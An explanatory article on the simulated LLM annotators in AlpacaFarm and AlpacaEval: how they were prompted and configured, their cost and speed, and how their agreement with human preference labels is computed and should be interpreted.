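# Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval and their agreement with human labelers

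## What do AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval ask a language model to judge?

A group based mainly at Stanford University released AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, two related pieces of research software, in May 2023. Both ask a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to read two answers to the same instruction and pick the better one, a job researchers had usually paid people to do. A simulated annotator is a language model that makes this choice with a fixed prompt and settings. AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated annotators to stand in for a crowd of human labelers in experiments on training methods. AlpacaEval uses a single one to judge answers in a benchmark that ranks finished models.

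A model standing in for human annotators is useful only if its choices resemble theirs in the ways that matter for the job. The two projects are well suited to studying this because they also collected and released about 20,000 human choices for comparison.

### The task and the label

The task starts with an instruction, which is a request in ordinary language. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Tell me something about alpacas". Most such requests have many acceptable answers and no answer key, so a computer cannot mark the answers as it would a multiple-choice test. Comparing answers is easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human judgments, argues that a central reason such training works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

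A pairwise preference label consists of an instruction x, two answers y₀ and y₁, and a bit z that marks the better answer. Dubois and colleagues assume that z depends on a reward function R(x, y), which measures how good a person finds answer y to instruction x. Nobody can observe R directly, but z gives a possibly noisy indication of which answer has the higher reward.

The guidelines told human labelers to consider whether each answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked more, and then to decide by their own judgment. A label marks the better of two answers, even if both are bad. In one worked example, the instruction is to replace the first verb in "I love surfing" with a synonym. One answer is "I hate surfing", and the other drops the sentence and talks about going surfing tomorrow. Both are wrong, but the guidelines recommend the first because it at least changes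 the verb.

Labelers could also mark an answer as only slightly better, which they did in around 18% of cases, but they could not declare a tie. For their experiments, Dubois and colleagues merged the slight preferences with the clear ones. The resulting labels don't show how large the difference was, or whether accuracy or style decided it.

### Training on labels

Researchers use these labels both to train models and to evaluate them. For training, AlpacaFarm follows a method from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, with 40 contractors supplying the human judgments.

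Training a model to follow instructions begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model that has only learned to continue text trains on instructions paired with good answers until it answers requests instead of continuing them.

Next comes the reward model, which learns from preference labels to give any answer a score. AlpacaFarm fits it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

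$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) = \frac{e^{\hat R(x,y_1)}}{e^{\hat R(x,y_0)} + e^{\hat R(x,y_1)}}$$

Here R̂ is the reward model's estimate of the hidden R. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to write answers the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned starting point. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers to an instruction (1,024 by default in AlpacaFarm) and returns the one with the highest score. Neither method collects new labels, so both also optimize for any errors in what the reward model learned from the labelers.

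Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Win rate

For evaluation, both projects fix a reference model and compare every other model's answers with its answers to the same instructions. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge picks the evaluated model's answer. Suppose a new model and the reference model each answer five instructions:

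| Instruction | Judge's choice | Score for the new model | Judge's probability for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New model | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Reference | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | New model | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | New model | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Reference | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 60% | 56% |

The new model wins three of five comparisons, a win rate of 60%. If the two models had given identical answers to the fifth instruction, AlpacaEval would have counted half a win and the rate would have been 70%. The last column shows a refinement in the benchmark's second version, which averages the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no choices, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

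Five comparisons are too few to give a precise estimate. The standard error of that 60% is about 24 percentage points. With the 805 instructions that both projects use, it falls to 1.7 points.

A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. A win rate is meaningful only relative to the reference model. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% on the original AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the reference was OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, according to the project's documentation on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 won only 23.6% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, the reference in the second version. The judge had also changed, but most of a gap that large must come from the stronger reference model.

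AlpacaFarm also used text-davinci-003 (Davinci003 in the paper) as its reference, because researchers knew it well and it performed about as well as the small models being trained. This choice is sensible because win rates against a far stronger or weaker reference would all cluster near 0 or 100%, making differences between training methods hard to see.

### Why build a simulator?

In early 2023, researchers outside the large companies knew little about which parts of the training recipe mattered. OpenAI had disclosed that only Davinci003 in its instruct series used reinforcement learning (PPO). Its predecessor already worked well, so some people doubted that reinforcement learning added much. Open experiments could have settled this, but they needed human labels. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 to label the answer pairs for one training set of 10,000 instructions, plus $242 for each model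 they evaluated. In slides on the project, they note that collecting labels takes days to weeks. They estimate that a whole experiment costs $3,150 and takes days with human labelers, compared with $70 and hours in simulation.

Those sums are small for the industry. Lambert writes that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

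Dubois and colleagues planned to try out training methods cheaply in simulation, then rerun the promising ones with human labels. To check that this would work, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers. They then ran training methods on the resulting model in two setups, one where simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the results, and one where people did both. They would count the simulator a success if both setups ranked the methods in the same order. They state that producing a good model from simulated labels was not the goal.

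A simulator for choosing training methods should reproduce the labelers' flaws as well as their good sense. People disagree with one another, contradict themselves and have their own tastes, and a method that does well on consistent labels may do badly on labels that vary in these ways. A simulator that produced only consistent labels would not reveal this weakness. AlpacaFarm therefore draws simulated annotators at random from a varied pool and, for training, deliberately reverses some of the labels.

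By default, AlpacaEval removes the variation that AlpacaFarm had added, because a benchmark should give the same score when someone runs it again. The PyPI page recommends AlpacaEval for every use outside AlpacaFarm, mainly for quick checks during model development, and warns against relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model.

The two projects therefore seek different kinds of agreement with human labelers. AlpacaEval's judge should match the majority human judgment as often as possible, while AlpacaFarm's pool should behave like a typical labeler, including by disagreeing with the majority fairly often.

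### The 805 instructions

A benchmark also needs instructions that resemble what people really ask. In the week of March 13, 2023, anyone on the internet could try Stanford's Alpaca model, and Dubois and colleagues recorded about 300,000 queries. They couldn't publish the queries because of privacy rules, so they used them as a guide for combining public test sets.

The evaluation set has 805 instructions from five sources. The largest share (252) comes from the test set of Self-Instruct, a 2022 project that used a language model to generate its own training instructions. Another 188 come from Open Assistant, a volunteer effort to build an open chatbot, and 156 come from Koala, a dialogue model for academic research. The rest come from Anthropic's helpfulness test set (129) and the open chatbot Vicuna (80). One instruction asks for the causes of the Great Depression, another for help with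 handwriting, and another for Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as a rap song.

To see whether this mixture could replace the real queries, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 demo instructions by hand, leaving out any that were unsafe, contained personal details or asked about the chatbot itself. They then computed simulated win rates for 11 systems on both sets of instructions. The results matched closely, with an r² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). This is good evidence that the public instructions can stand in for that week's traffic, but much weaker evidence about harder uses, since the demo queries were fairly simple and had no follow-ups. The PyPI page acknowledges this limitation and adds that simple instructions probably make the best commercial models look closer to open ones than they are.

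The 805 instructions are more than enough to tell models apart when the gaps between them are large. On AlpacaEval's first version, 50 instructions were enough to separate most pairs of models on a short leaderboard, and 150 were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs. Self-Instruct, which contributed the most instructions, was the least useful of the five sources for separating models when the developers compared equal-sized samples.

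AlpacaEval uses the same instructions as AlpacaFarm but makes two changes. About a quarter of the instructions had two parts, a request and a text to apply it to, and AlpacaEval joins these into one. It also raises the limit on answer length, including for the reference model, from 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,000. Win rates from the two projects are therefore not comparable.

### The human labels

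AlpacaFarm's human labelers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for pay. The AlpacaFarm paper's five student authors labeled a shared set of answer pairs and kept 25 on which a majority of them agreed. Thirty-four workers labeled these pairs as a test, and Dubois and colleagues hired the 16 who agreed with the student authors more than 70% of the time, or on at least 18 of the 25 pairs. Median pay was $21 an hour.

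The researchers later dropped one worker and deleted that person's labels because they matched GPT-4's only about half the time, as expected by chance. This was probably the right decision, but it means GPT-4's choices had a small influence on whose labels counted as human. The number of workers behind the final data is a little unclear, since it is 16 in the documentation but 13 in the paper's discussion of limitations. Either way, the group is small and was screened for agreement with the researchers' own judgment, which matters when interpreting any agreement figure based on their labels.

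Apart from the training labels, the group released two sets of human data. The larger has 17,701 labels that compare 22 models with text-davinci-003. Thirteen of the 22 came from AlpacaFarm's own experiments with human-feedback methods and two from its supervised fine-tuning; six were OpenAI models, and the last was LLaMA 7B without further training. The set has almost exactly one label for each model on each of the 805 instructions, which is enough to rank the models as people would, but not to measure how often people disagree about the same pair.

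The cross-annotation set has about 650 pairs of answers, sampled to cover the different models and instruction sources. Four people labeled each pair, so each person's label can be checked against the majority of the other three. A simulated annotator's labels can be checked the same way, so models and people can be compared on the same scale.

### Timeline

The benchmark has changed twice since its release, so an AlpacaEval score is hard to interpret without its version.

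| Date | Release | Reference model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AlpacaFarm | text-davinci-003 | Pool of 13 simulated annotators |
| May 2023 | AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| January 3, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| March 12, 2024 | Length-controlled win rates | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, with a statistical correction |

The March 2024 correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. It has been the default since then, with the plain win rate still shown beside it. All the models in the table are old, but the benchmark remains in use. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (July 2026) reports both AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for the models it trains.

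## How were the simulated annotators built, and what did they cost?

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators by prompting models that OpenAI already sold access to, varying both the prompts and the models. They did not train any model to act as a labeler. AlpacaEval later used one new prompt with much of the same code.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the pool has to compare two answers to "Tell me something about alpacas", one from a newly trained model and one from Davinci003, the reference model. The procedure that Dubois and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

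1. The software draws one of the 13 annotators at random.
2. It shuffles the two answers, because the annotators often prefer whichever answer comes first.
3. It inserts the instruction and the answers into that annotator's prompt.
4. It sends the prompt to the annotator's model and samples a reply at temperature 1.0.
5. It finds the choice in the reply and undoes the shuffle to work out which model won.

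Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At 1.0, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that puts 70% on the first answer and 30% on the second will choose the first in about seven runs out of ten. So the same annotator can label the same pair differently on a second run, with the answers in the same order.

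The prompt contains guidelines on what makes a good answer, usually followed by a few worked examples of comparisons. Slides by Dubois and colleagues from October 2023 show a GPT-4 prompt that opens by describing an assistant "whose goal is to select the preferred output for a given instruction". Each annotator has two versions of its prompt, one for standalone instructions and one for instructions that come with a text to work on.

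Worked examples make a prompt long, and OpenAI charges by the token, so the researchers put up to five comparisons into a single GPT-4 prompt after one shared set of examples. During development, they found that they could fit as many as 20 without a significant loss in performance. Numbering every instruction and answer helped, as did presenting some of the worked examples as a batch.

A drawback of batching is that the AlpacaEval package, according to its PyPI page, discards every label in a batch if the reply doesn't contain exactly as many choices as the batch has comparisons.

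### What varied among the 13

Five of the annotators used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. Annotators that shared a model differed mostly in their prompts, which varied in the number of worked examples, the batch size and the reply format (plain text or JSON, a standard format for structured data). The researchers also told one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones.

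None of the annotators has a persona, such as an age, a profession or a country. The 13 prompts come from different stages of the project, and the researchers kept them together because the mixture varied roughly as they wanted. The pool therefore models how much a crowd's labels vary, but gives little information about who disagrees with whom or why.

If the software is equally likely to draw each annotator, the chance that the pool prefers answer y₁ is the average of the 13 separate chances:

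$$p_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{k=1}^{13} p_k$$

GPT-4 supplies about 38% of the labels, and ChatGPT and Davinci003 about 31% each. Davinci003 also wrote the reference answers, so in nearly a third of evaluation comparisons it judges its own answer against another model's. This would bias those comparisons if models favor their own writing.

### Getting ChatGPT to choose

ChatGPT was the hardest of the three models to use. Small changes to the prompt's format affected it more, and its replies often contained no choice. One reply was "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", although the prompt explicitly required a choice.

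Dubois and colleagues found two fixes. They used OpenAI's interface to lower the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" and raise the probability of tokens for a valid choice. This worked well for short replies but could cause trouble when the model wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because the adjustment also affected the wording of the reasoning.

The other fix was to request a JSON object containing a short explanation and a true-or-false value showing whether the first answer was better. The software could ignore the explanation and read the value. In June 2023 the developers added AlpacaEval annotators that used function calling, an OpenAI feature for getting structured replies like this.

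Forcing a choice also kept the simulated labels in the same form as the human ones, which allowed no ties.

### Three versions for three purposes

AlpacaFarm uses these annotators in three configurations:

| Version | Annotators | Temperature | Share of labels flipped | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pool | All 13 | 1.0 | None | Computing win rates |
| Training pool | All 13 | 1.0 | 25% | Labels for training models |
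| Single GPT-4 annotator | One prompt from the pool | 0 | None | Comparison with a consistent annotator |

Drawing annotators at random from the pool imitates disagreement between people. Reversing a random share of the labels, called label flipping, imitates how one person might judge the same pair differently on another day. Dubois and colleagues chose to flip 25% of the labels after experiments with reward models trained at several flipping rates.

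The single GPT-4 annotator is described as deterministic, which is true for a given prompt. Its judgments can still vary because shuffling the two answers or moving a comparison within its batch changes the prompt.

### The arithmetic of label flipping

Let p be the probability that the pool prefers a particular answer. After flipping, that answer can win in two ways. Either the pool preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or the pool preferred the other answer and the label flipped:

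$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

Now suppose the software instead replaces half the labels, chosen at random, with the toss of a fair coin. The answer wins with probability p in the half that the pool labels and with probability 0.5 in the other half:

$$0.5\,p + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

Labeling a random half of the pairs by coin toss is equivalent to flipping a random 25% of the pool's labels. Out of 1,000 pairs, 500 get a coin toss. About 250 of those tosses match the label the pool would have given, and the other 250 or so reverse it.

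AlpacaFarm labels half the pairs by coin toss because coin tosses are free. The software can choose these pairs before it contacts OpenAI, so it sends only the other half. This halves the time and price of labeling a training set.

The same formula applies to win rates. If 25% of the judge's labels were flipped at random, a true win rate of w would become 0.25 + 0.5w. In AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluation, ChatGPT scored 61.4% against Davinci003 and the model trained with PPO scored 46.8%. With flipping, these would become 55.7% and 48.4%. Every win rate moves halfway toward 50%, so the order of the models stays the same. More generally, flipping a share f of the labels gives a win rate of f + (1 − 2f)w, which preserves the order as long as f is below one half.

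For this reason, Dubois and colleagues state that uniform noise doesn't change model rankings, and they leave it out of the evaluation pool. This is true of the true win rates, but an actual evaluation estimates them from a limited number of comparisons. Flipping halves the gap between ChatGPT and the PPO model from 14.6 points to 7.3, while the standard error of each win rate stays at about 1.7 points. With 805 instructions, the gap shrinks from roughly six standard errors of the difference to three, which is still enough to tell the two models apart. Models with closer win rates would swap places more often, and separating them as reliably as before would take about four times as many comparisons, so leaving out the noise is the right choice for evaluation.

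Flipping has a stronger effect on training, because it limits how certain any label can be. If all 13 annotators always preferred the same answer, that answer would still win only 75% of the time after flipping. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% chance corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3). A reward model that fitted the flipped labels perfectly would never score two answers further apart than that, however much better one was.

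The noise is also probably cruder than human error. It flips labels just as often when one answer is obviously better as when the two are close, whereas people presumably make most of their inconsistent choices when the answers are hard to tell apart.

### AlpacaEval's single annotator

AlpacaEval's first version replaced the pool with one GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. The software looks for a stored label for the same instruction and pair of answers, and reuses it if there is one. Otherwise it shuffles the answers, puts them into the prompt, sends the prompt to GPT-4 and extracts the preference from the reply.

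AlpacaEval's developers took the stored labels, the shuffling and most of the settings from AlpacaFarm, and the form of the question from Aviary, another project that used GPT-4 to compare models' answers. AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt had the model pick the preferable answer, while Aviary's had it rank the answers by preference. Aviary used a temperature of 0.9 and didn't shuffle the answers.

The developers added shuffling to Aviary's annotator and lowered its temperature. It then agreed slightly more often with the human labelers, but it also favored long answers more strongly. The developers reworded the prompt to reduce this preference, and the result became AlpacaEval's default judge.

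The new prompt has no worked examples, so batching saves less. Batching would also have been hard with AlpacaEval's longer answers. Five comparisons at the new length limit could take up 20,000 tokens, and GPT-4's context window at the time held only about 8,000. Under AlpacaFarm's limit, five comparisons had needed at most 3,000 tokens plus the prompt.

The developers dropped the pool to make scores repeatable. According to the PyPI page, the pool's variation may also be unwanted when the goal is to train a better model. When annotators are drawn at random, some differences between models depend on which annotator judged each one. Using a single annotator avoids this. The package also derives every random choice, such as the order of the answers, from the instruction, so two models that answer the same instruction are judged under the same conditions. Researchers who want the old behavior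 can still select the AlpacaFarm pool and set a flipping rate of 0.25.

### AlpacaEval 2.0

The second version, from January 2024, switched the judge to GPT-4 Turbo, which cost about half as much as GPT-4. The judge now replies with a single token that identifies the better answer, which saves more time and money. The software also records the probabilities that it averages to compute the win rate.

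A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. Suppose the token for the evaluated model's answer has a probability of 0.63, and the token for the reference model's answer has 0.27. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3, and the comparison counts as 0.7 of a win. AlpacaFarm's pool would have drawn a single label from these probabilities and recorded a whole win or a whole loss. Averaged over many runs, the two methods would give the same number, but recording the probability removes the random variation that drawing a label adds to a single run.

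A one-token reply contains no explanation for researchers to check, so the package includes another GPT-4 Turbo annotator that writes a short explanation with its ranking. The PyPI page shows an example about how US states got their names. The annotator preferred the reference model's answer, saying it was more detailed and better structured, and described the other as accurate but less comprehensive. Such explanations make it easier to spot what a judge might be rewarding, although they may not give the real reasons for its choice.

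### Prices and speed

All the prices below date from 2023 and 2024. Dubois and colleagues put human labels at $300 per 1,000. Simulated labels cost $12 per 1,000 from the evaluation pool (25 times cheaper) and $6 per 1,000 from the training pool, which adds random noise (50 times cheaper).

Dubois and colleagues described simulated annotators as 45 times cheaper than human labelers in the abstract they posted in May 2023 and in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but as 50 times cheaper in the abstract of a later revision. They don't explain the 45, but it probably refers to the cost of a whole experiment. Labeling 10,000 training pairs at $6 per 1,000 costs $60, and judging one model on 805 instructions at $12 per 1,000 costs just under $10. The total matches their estimate of $70 for an experiment in simulation, and their estimate of $3,150 with human labelers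 is exactly 45 times as much.

The October 2023 slides list the human price as $2,000 per 1,000 labels, but at that rate the training set would have cost $20,000. The researchers reported paying $3,000 for it, so $300 per 1,000 labels is more believable.

The AlpacaEval developers measured the price and speed of many annotators on the cross-annotation set. Most of the figures in this table come from the PyPI page, and those for Aviary come from an earlier PyPI version:

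| Annotator | Price per 1,000 labels | Time per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | $300 | 10.2 hours |
| AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt, in batches of five | $15.30 | 15 minutes |
| AlpacaEval, first version (GPT-4) | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| Aviary (GPT-4) | $12.80 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo with an explanation | $6.30 | 33 minutes |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 Turbo, one token) | $4.30 (probable) | 4 minutes (probable) |
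| ChatGPT with a simple prompt | $0.80 | 5 minutes |

The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are probably right but not certain, because the table on the PyPI page lists the GPT-4 Turbo annotator with explanations twice, at different prices. The cheaper, much faster entry is most likely mislabeled, since its price and speed fit an annotator that writes a single token.

AlpacaEval's first judge cost slightly more than AlpacaFarm's evaluation pool, in which eight of the 13 annotators used cheaper models than GPT-4. Replacing the pool did make the benchmark more consistent. AlpacaEval 2.0 then cut the price by about two thirds.

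At these rates, judging one model on all 805 instructions would cost about $11 and take 20 minutes with the first version, or about $3.50 and three minutes with the second. The PyPI page gives an upper limit of $10 for version 2.0. Longer answers may explain the higher figure, since the cross-annotation set contains AlpacaFarm's shorter answers.

The times are less comparable than the prices. The human time is an estimate for one worker, at about 37 seconds per pair, but several workers can share the job. The model times depend on how many requests OpenAI accepted at once and how busy its servers were.

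The price per label also excludes the cost of testing the annotator. At $300 per 1,000 labels, the 2,596 human labels in the cross-annotation set would have cost about $780, and the 17,701 used to rank models about $5,300. Because the group released both sets, other researchers can test a new annotator without hiring people to label outputs. In the standard test, the annotator labels each of the roughly 650 pairs four times, which would cost about $35 with AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge.

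## How often did they agree with human labelers?

AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of human labelers 65% of the time, and AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge did so 69.2% of the time. A single human labeler, measured the same way, did so about 66% of the time. These figures are the main reason for calling the simulated annotators human-level, but they need careful reading because they measure agreement with the noisy opinion of a small group of people.

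### Counting agreement

Human agreement is how often one label matches the majority of three human labels on the same pair of answers. To score people, the software sets aside one of the four labels for each pair in the cross-annotation set and checks whether it matches the majority of the other three. It repeats this for each of the four labels, then averages the results across all labels and the roughly 650 pairs. For simulated annotators, according to the PyPI page, the model's label replaces the one set aside.

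With two possible answers, A and B, four people can produce only three kinds of pattern:

| Labels from four people | Average score of the four people | Score of a judge that picks A |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 100% | 100% |
| AAAB | 75% | 100% |
| AABB | 0% | 50% |

When three people choose A and one chooses B, human agreement is 75%, because the three who chose A each match the majority of the other three people and the fourth doesn't. An even split gives 0%, because two of the other three people disagree with whichever label the software sets aside. A judge that picks A gets 50% on an even split, because the majority of the remaining labels is A whenever the software sets aside a B, which is half the time.

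Random guessing still averages 50%, as it should, even though 0% for an even split looks harsh. Four people choosing by coin toss would all agree on 1/8 of the pairs, split three to one on 1/2, and split evenly on 3/8. Their average score would be 1/8 × 100% + 1/2 × 75% + 3/8 × 0% = 50%.

### The figures

Dubois and colleagues report 65% agreement for the evaluation pool, 66% for a human labeler and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt. The pool was meant to behave like a typical labeler, so a score just below the human one fits that aim. The training version flips some labels, so its agreement should be lower, at 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 57.5%.

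AlpacaEval's developers later scored a wider range of annotators on the same human labels. These are the figures on the PyPI page:

| Annotator | Human agreement | Gap to one human labeler (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviary's GPT-4 prompt, with shuffling and a lower temperature | 69.8% | +4.1 |
| AlpacaEval, first version (GPT-4) | 69.2% | +3.5 |
| Aviary (GPT-4) | 69.1% | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with an explanation | 68.6% | +2.9 |
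| Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta | 67.5% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 66.9% | +1.2 |
| AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt | 66.4% | +0.7 |
| One human labeler | 65.7% | 0 |
| Claude, from Anthropic | 65.3% | −0.4 |
| Vicuna's judge (GPT-4) | 65.3% | −0.4 |
| Davinci003 | 64.1% | −1.6 |
| ChatGPT with a simple prompt | 57.3% | −8.4 |

The page has no clearly labeled figure for AlpacaEval 2.0's judge, because of the same duplicate name that makes its price uncertain.

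Most of the annotators are within a few points of the human figure. ChatGPT is the exception, at only seven points better than guessing. The prompt also affected agreement. Vicuna's judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and picks the higher one, while Aviary's ranks the two answers directly. Both used GPT-4, but Vicuna's judge and the best version of Aviary's differ by 4.5 points, which is more than any GPT-4 annotator differs from a person.

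In absolute terms, agreement was modest for both simulated annotators and humans. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge disagreed with the majority on the equivalent of about 200 of the 650 pairs, and a typical human labeler disagreed on about 223.

### How a judge can beat the human figure

The PyPI page describes AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge as better than humans on agreement, price and speed. Higher agreement doesn't mean that GPT-4 judges answers better than people do. People misread answers, get tired and have personal tastes, all of which can make one person's label differ from the majority's. A judge that always followed the most common taste would avoid those disagreements without understanding the answers any better.

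An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every pair has a side that most people would favor, and each person picks it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority of three people picks it is

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

and the chance that one more person matches that majority is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If p is 75%, q is about 84%, and one person scores about 67%. A judge that always picks the side most people would favor scores q, about 17 points higher than one person. It has the same preferences as people, but without the random variation in their choices.

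A simulated annotator can therefore score above the human figure. Similarly, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove that when labels are categories, predicting the majority label on every item gives the best possible score on their own measure of annotator quality.

In AlpacaFarm's data, how far a judge could score above the human figure of 65.7% depends on how disagreement was spread over the pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, each person would have picked the majority side about 74% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 83%. If instead everyone agreed on about 31% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect judge would score 65.7%, the same as a person, because it could only guess on the random pairs. Real pairs presumably fall between these extremes. GPT-4's 69.2% could therefore be close to the best possible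 score or as much as 14 points below it, and the agreement figures alone aren't enough to determine which.

### Sampling error

The cross-annotation set is small for comparing annotators that are so close together. If each of 650 pairs gave a single yes-or-no result, a share of 67% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{650}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

Averaging over four labels per pair lowers this to roughly 1.5. People and models are also scored on the same pairs, which makes the comparison slightly more precise. The standard error of the difference between a model and a human labeler is probably about 2 points.

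AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge led by 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 7.5. It was probably ahead, but a tie is possible. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would take around 1,500 pairs. The developers also compared many annotators on the same 650 pairs, and the top scores in a large comparison are usually partly due to luck.

The pool's agreement was about one point below a human labeler's, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to 3. This is consistent with the pool matching a human labeler or being noticeably worse. ChatGPT's deficit is clearly real, at about four standard errors.

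Some published figures also vary by two or three points. The PyPI page gives Vicuna's judge 65.3% in its table and 63.2% in its text. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotators appear at 65%, 66.4% and 68% in different places, perhaps because the prompts were not always the same. Differences this small between annotators shouldn't carry much weight.

### What the human labels are worth

The calculation above treats the pairs as a random sample but the labelers as fixed. There were 13 or 16 labelers (the sources give both numbers), so each supplied an average of 6 to 8% of the labels. A different group could have produced different majorities, and the 2-point standard error doesn't include that uncertainty.

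The screening test also affected the human labels used as the standard. Its pass mark was 18 out of 25, which someone guessing at random would reach about 2% of the time. Someone who agreed with the authors on 65% of such pairs would pass about 31% of the time, and someone who agreed on 80% would pass about 89% of the time. The test removed careless workers well, but it also favored people who shared the authors' tastes. Labelers chosen this way probably agree with one another more than ordinary workers would, which raises the human agreement figure and also makes the majority label easier for a model to predict. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

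Dropping the worker who rarely matched GPT-4 may also have removed some sincere disagreement with GPT-4, the model behind the highest scores in the table. Removing one of so few workers probably changed the figures by at most a point or two, but the leads in question are only three or four points.

A more serious concern is that the human labelers tended to favor style, such as length and the presence of lists, over factual accuracy. AlpacaEval's developers found this when they looked through the labels, and they found the same tendency in the simulated annotators. This shared bias raises the agreement between the two. A simulated annotator that caught a factual error the human labelers had missed would score lower for it, while a rule that always picks the longer answer reaches 62.2% agreement. The developers recommend that users check an annotator against their own instructions and human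 labels.

"Human-level" here means only that the best simulated annotators predicted the majority choice of a small, screened group of crowdworkers about as well as one member of the group could.

### The same kind of judge on cleaner labels

Later work has tested similar judges on labels that people agree about more. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 models on four datasets of paired answers, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With a simple prompt that asks for the better answer and warns against common biases, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the human labels 84.2% of the time. That is far above any figure in AlpacaEval's table. The human labels are probably a large part of the reason, since even a capable judge can't reliably match labels that are partly random.

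Liu and colleagues also tested AlpacaEval's own prompt and format with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI:

| Dataset | Agreement between people | GPT-4o, simple prompt | GPT-4o, AlpacaEval's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions) | 90% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (pairs chosen to mislead a judge) | 95% | 84.5% | 70.2% |
| MT-Bench (conversations with chat models) | 81% | 79.8% | 83.7% |
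| InstruSum (summaries written to a specific request) | 100% | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| Average | | 85.7% | 81.1% |

InstruSum's agreement rate is 100% because Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all its annotators agreed. The agreement rates in the second column are calculated differently from AlpacaFarm's human agreement, so they give only a rough idea of how clear the right answers were.

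AlpacaEval's prompt did better than the simple prompt on MT-Bench, the dataset most like AlpacaEval's own task, and worse on the other three. Most of the average difference comes from the adversarial pairs, where AlpacaEval's prompt trailed by 14 points. People easily agree on these pairs, so the judge fell well short of human performance on them. A 2024 version of ChatGPT scored 36.4% on them, worse than chance, even with the simple prompt.

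The choice of prompt mattered more for weaker judges. Averaged over 25 open models, AlpacaEval's prompt scored 59.4% and the simple prompt 66.2%. The developers designed their prompt around GPT-4, and these results suggest that anyone who uses it with a different model should test the new combination.

### When can a model replace a labeler?

None of these percentages comes with a rule for how high is high enough. Calderon and colleagues propose one, which they call the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human labelers and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

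1. Set one labeler aside.
2. On each item, compare how many of the remaining labelers agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
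5. Repeat this for every labeler, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

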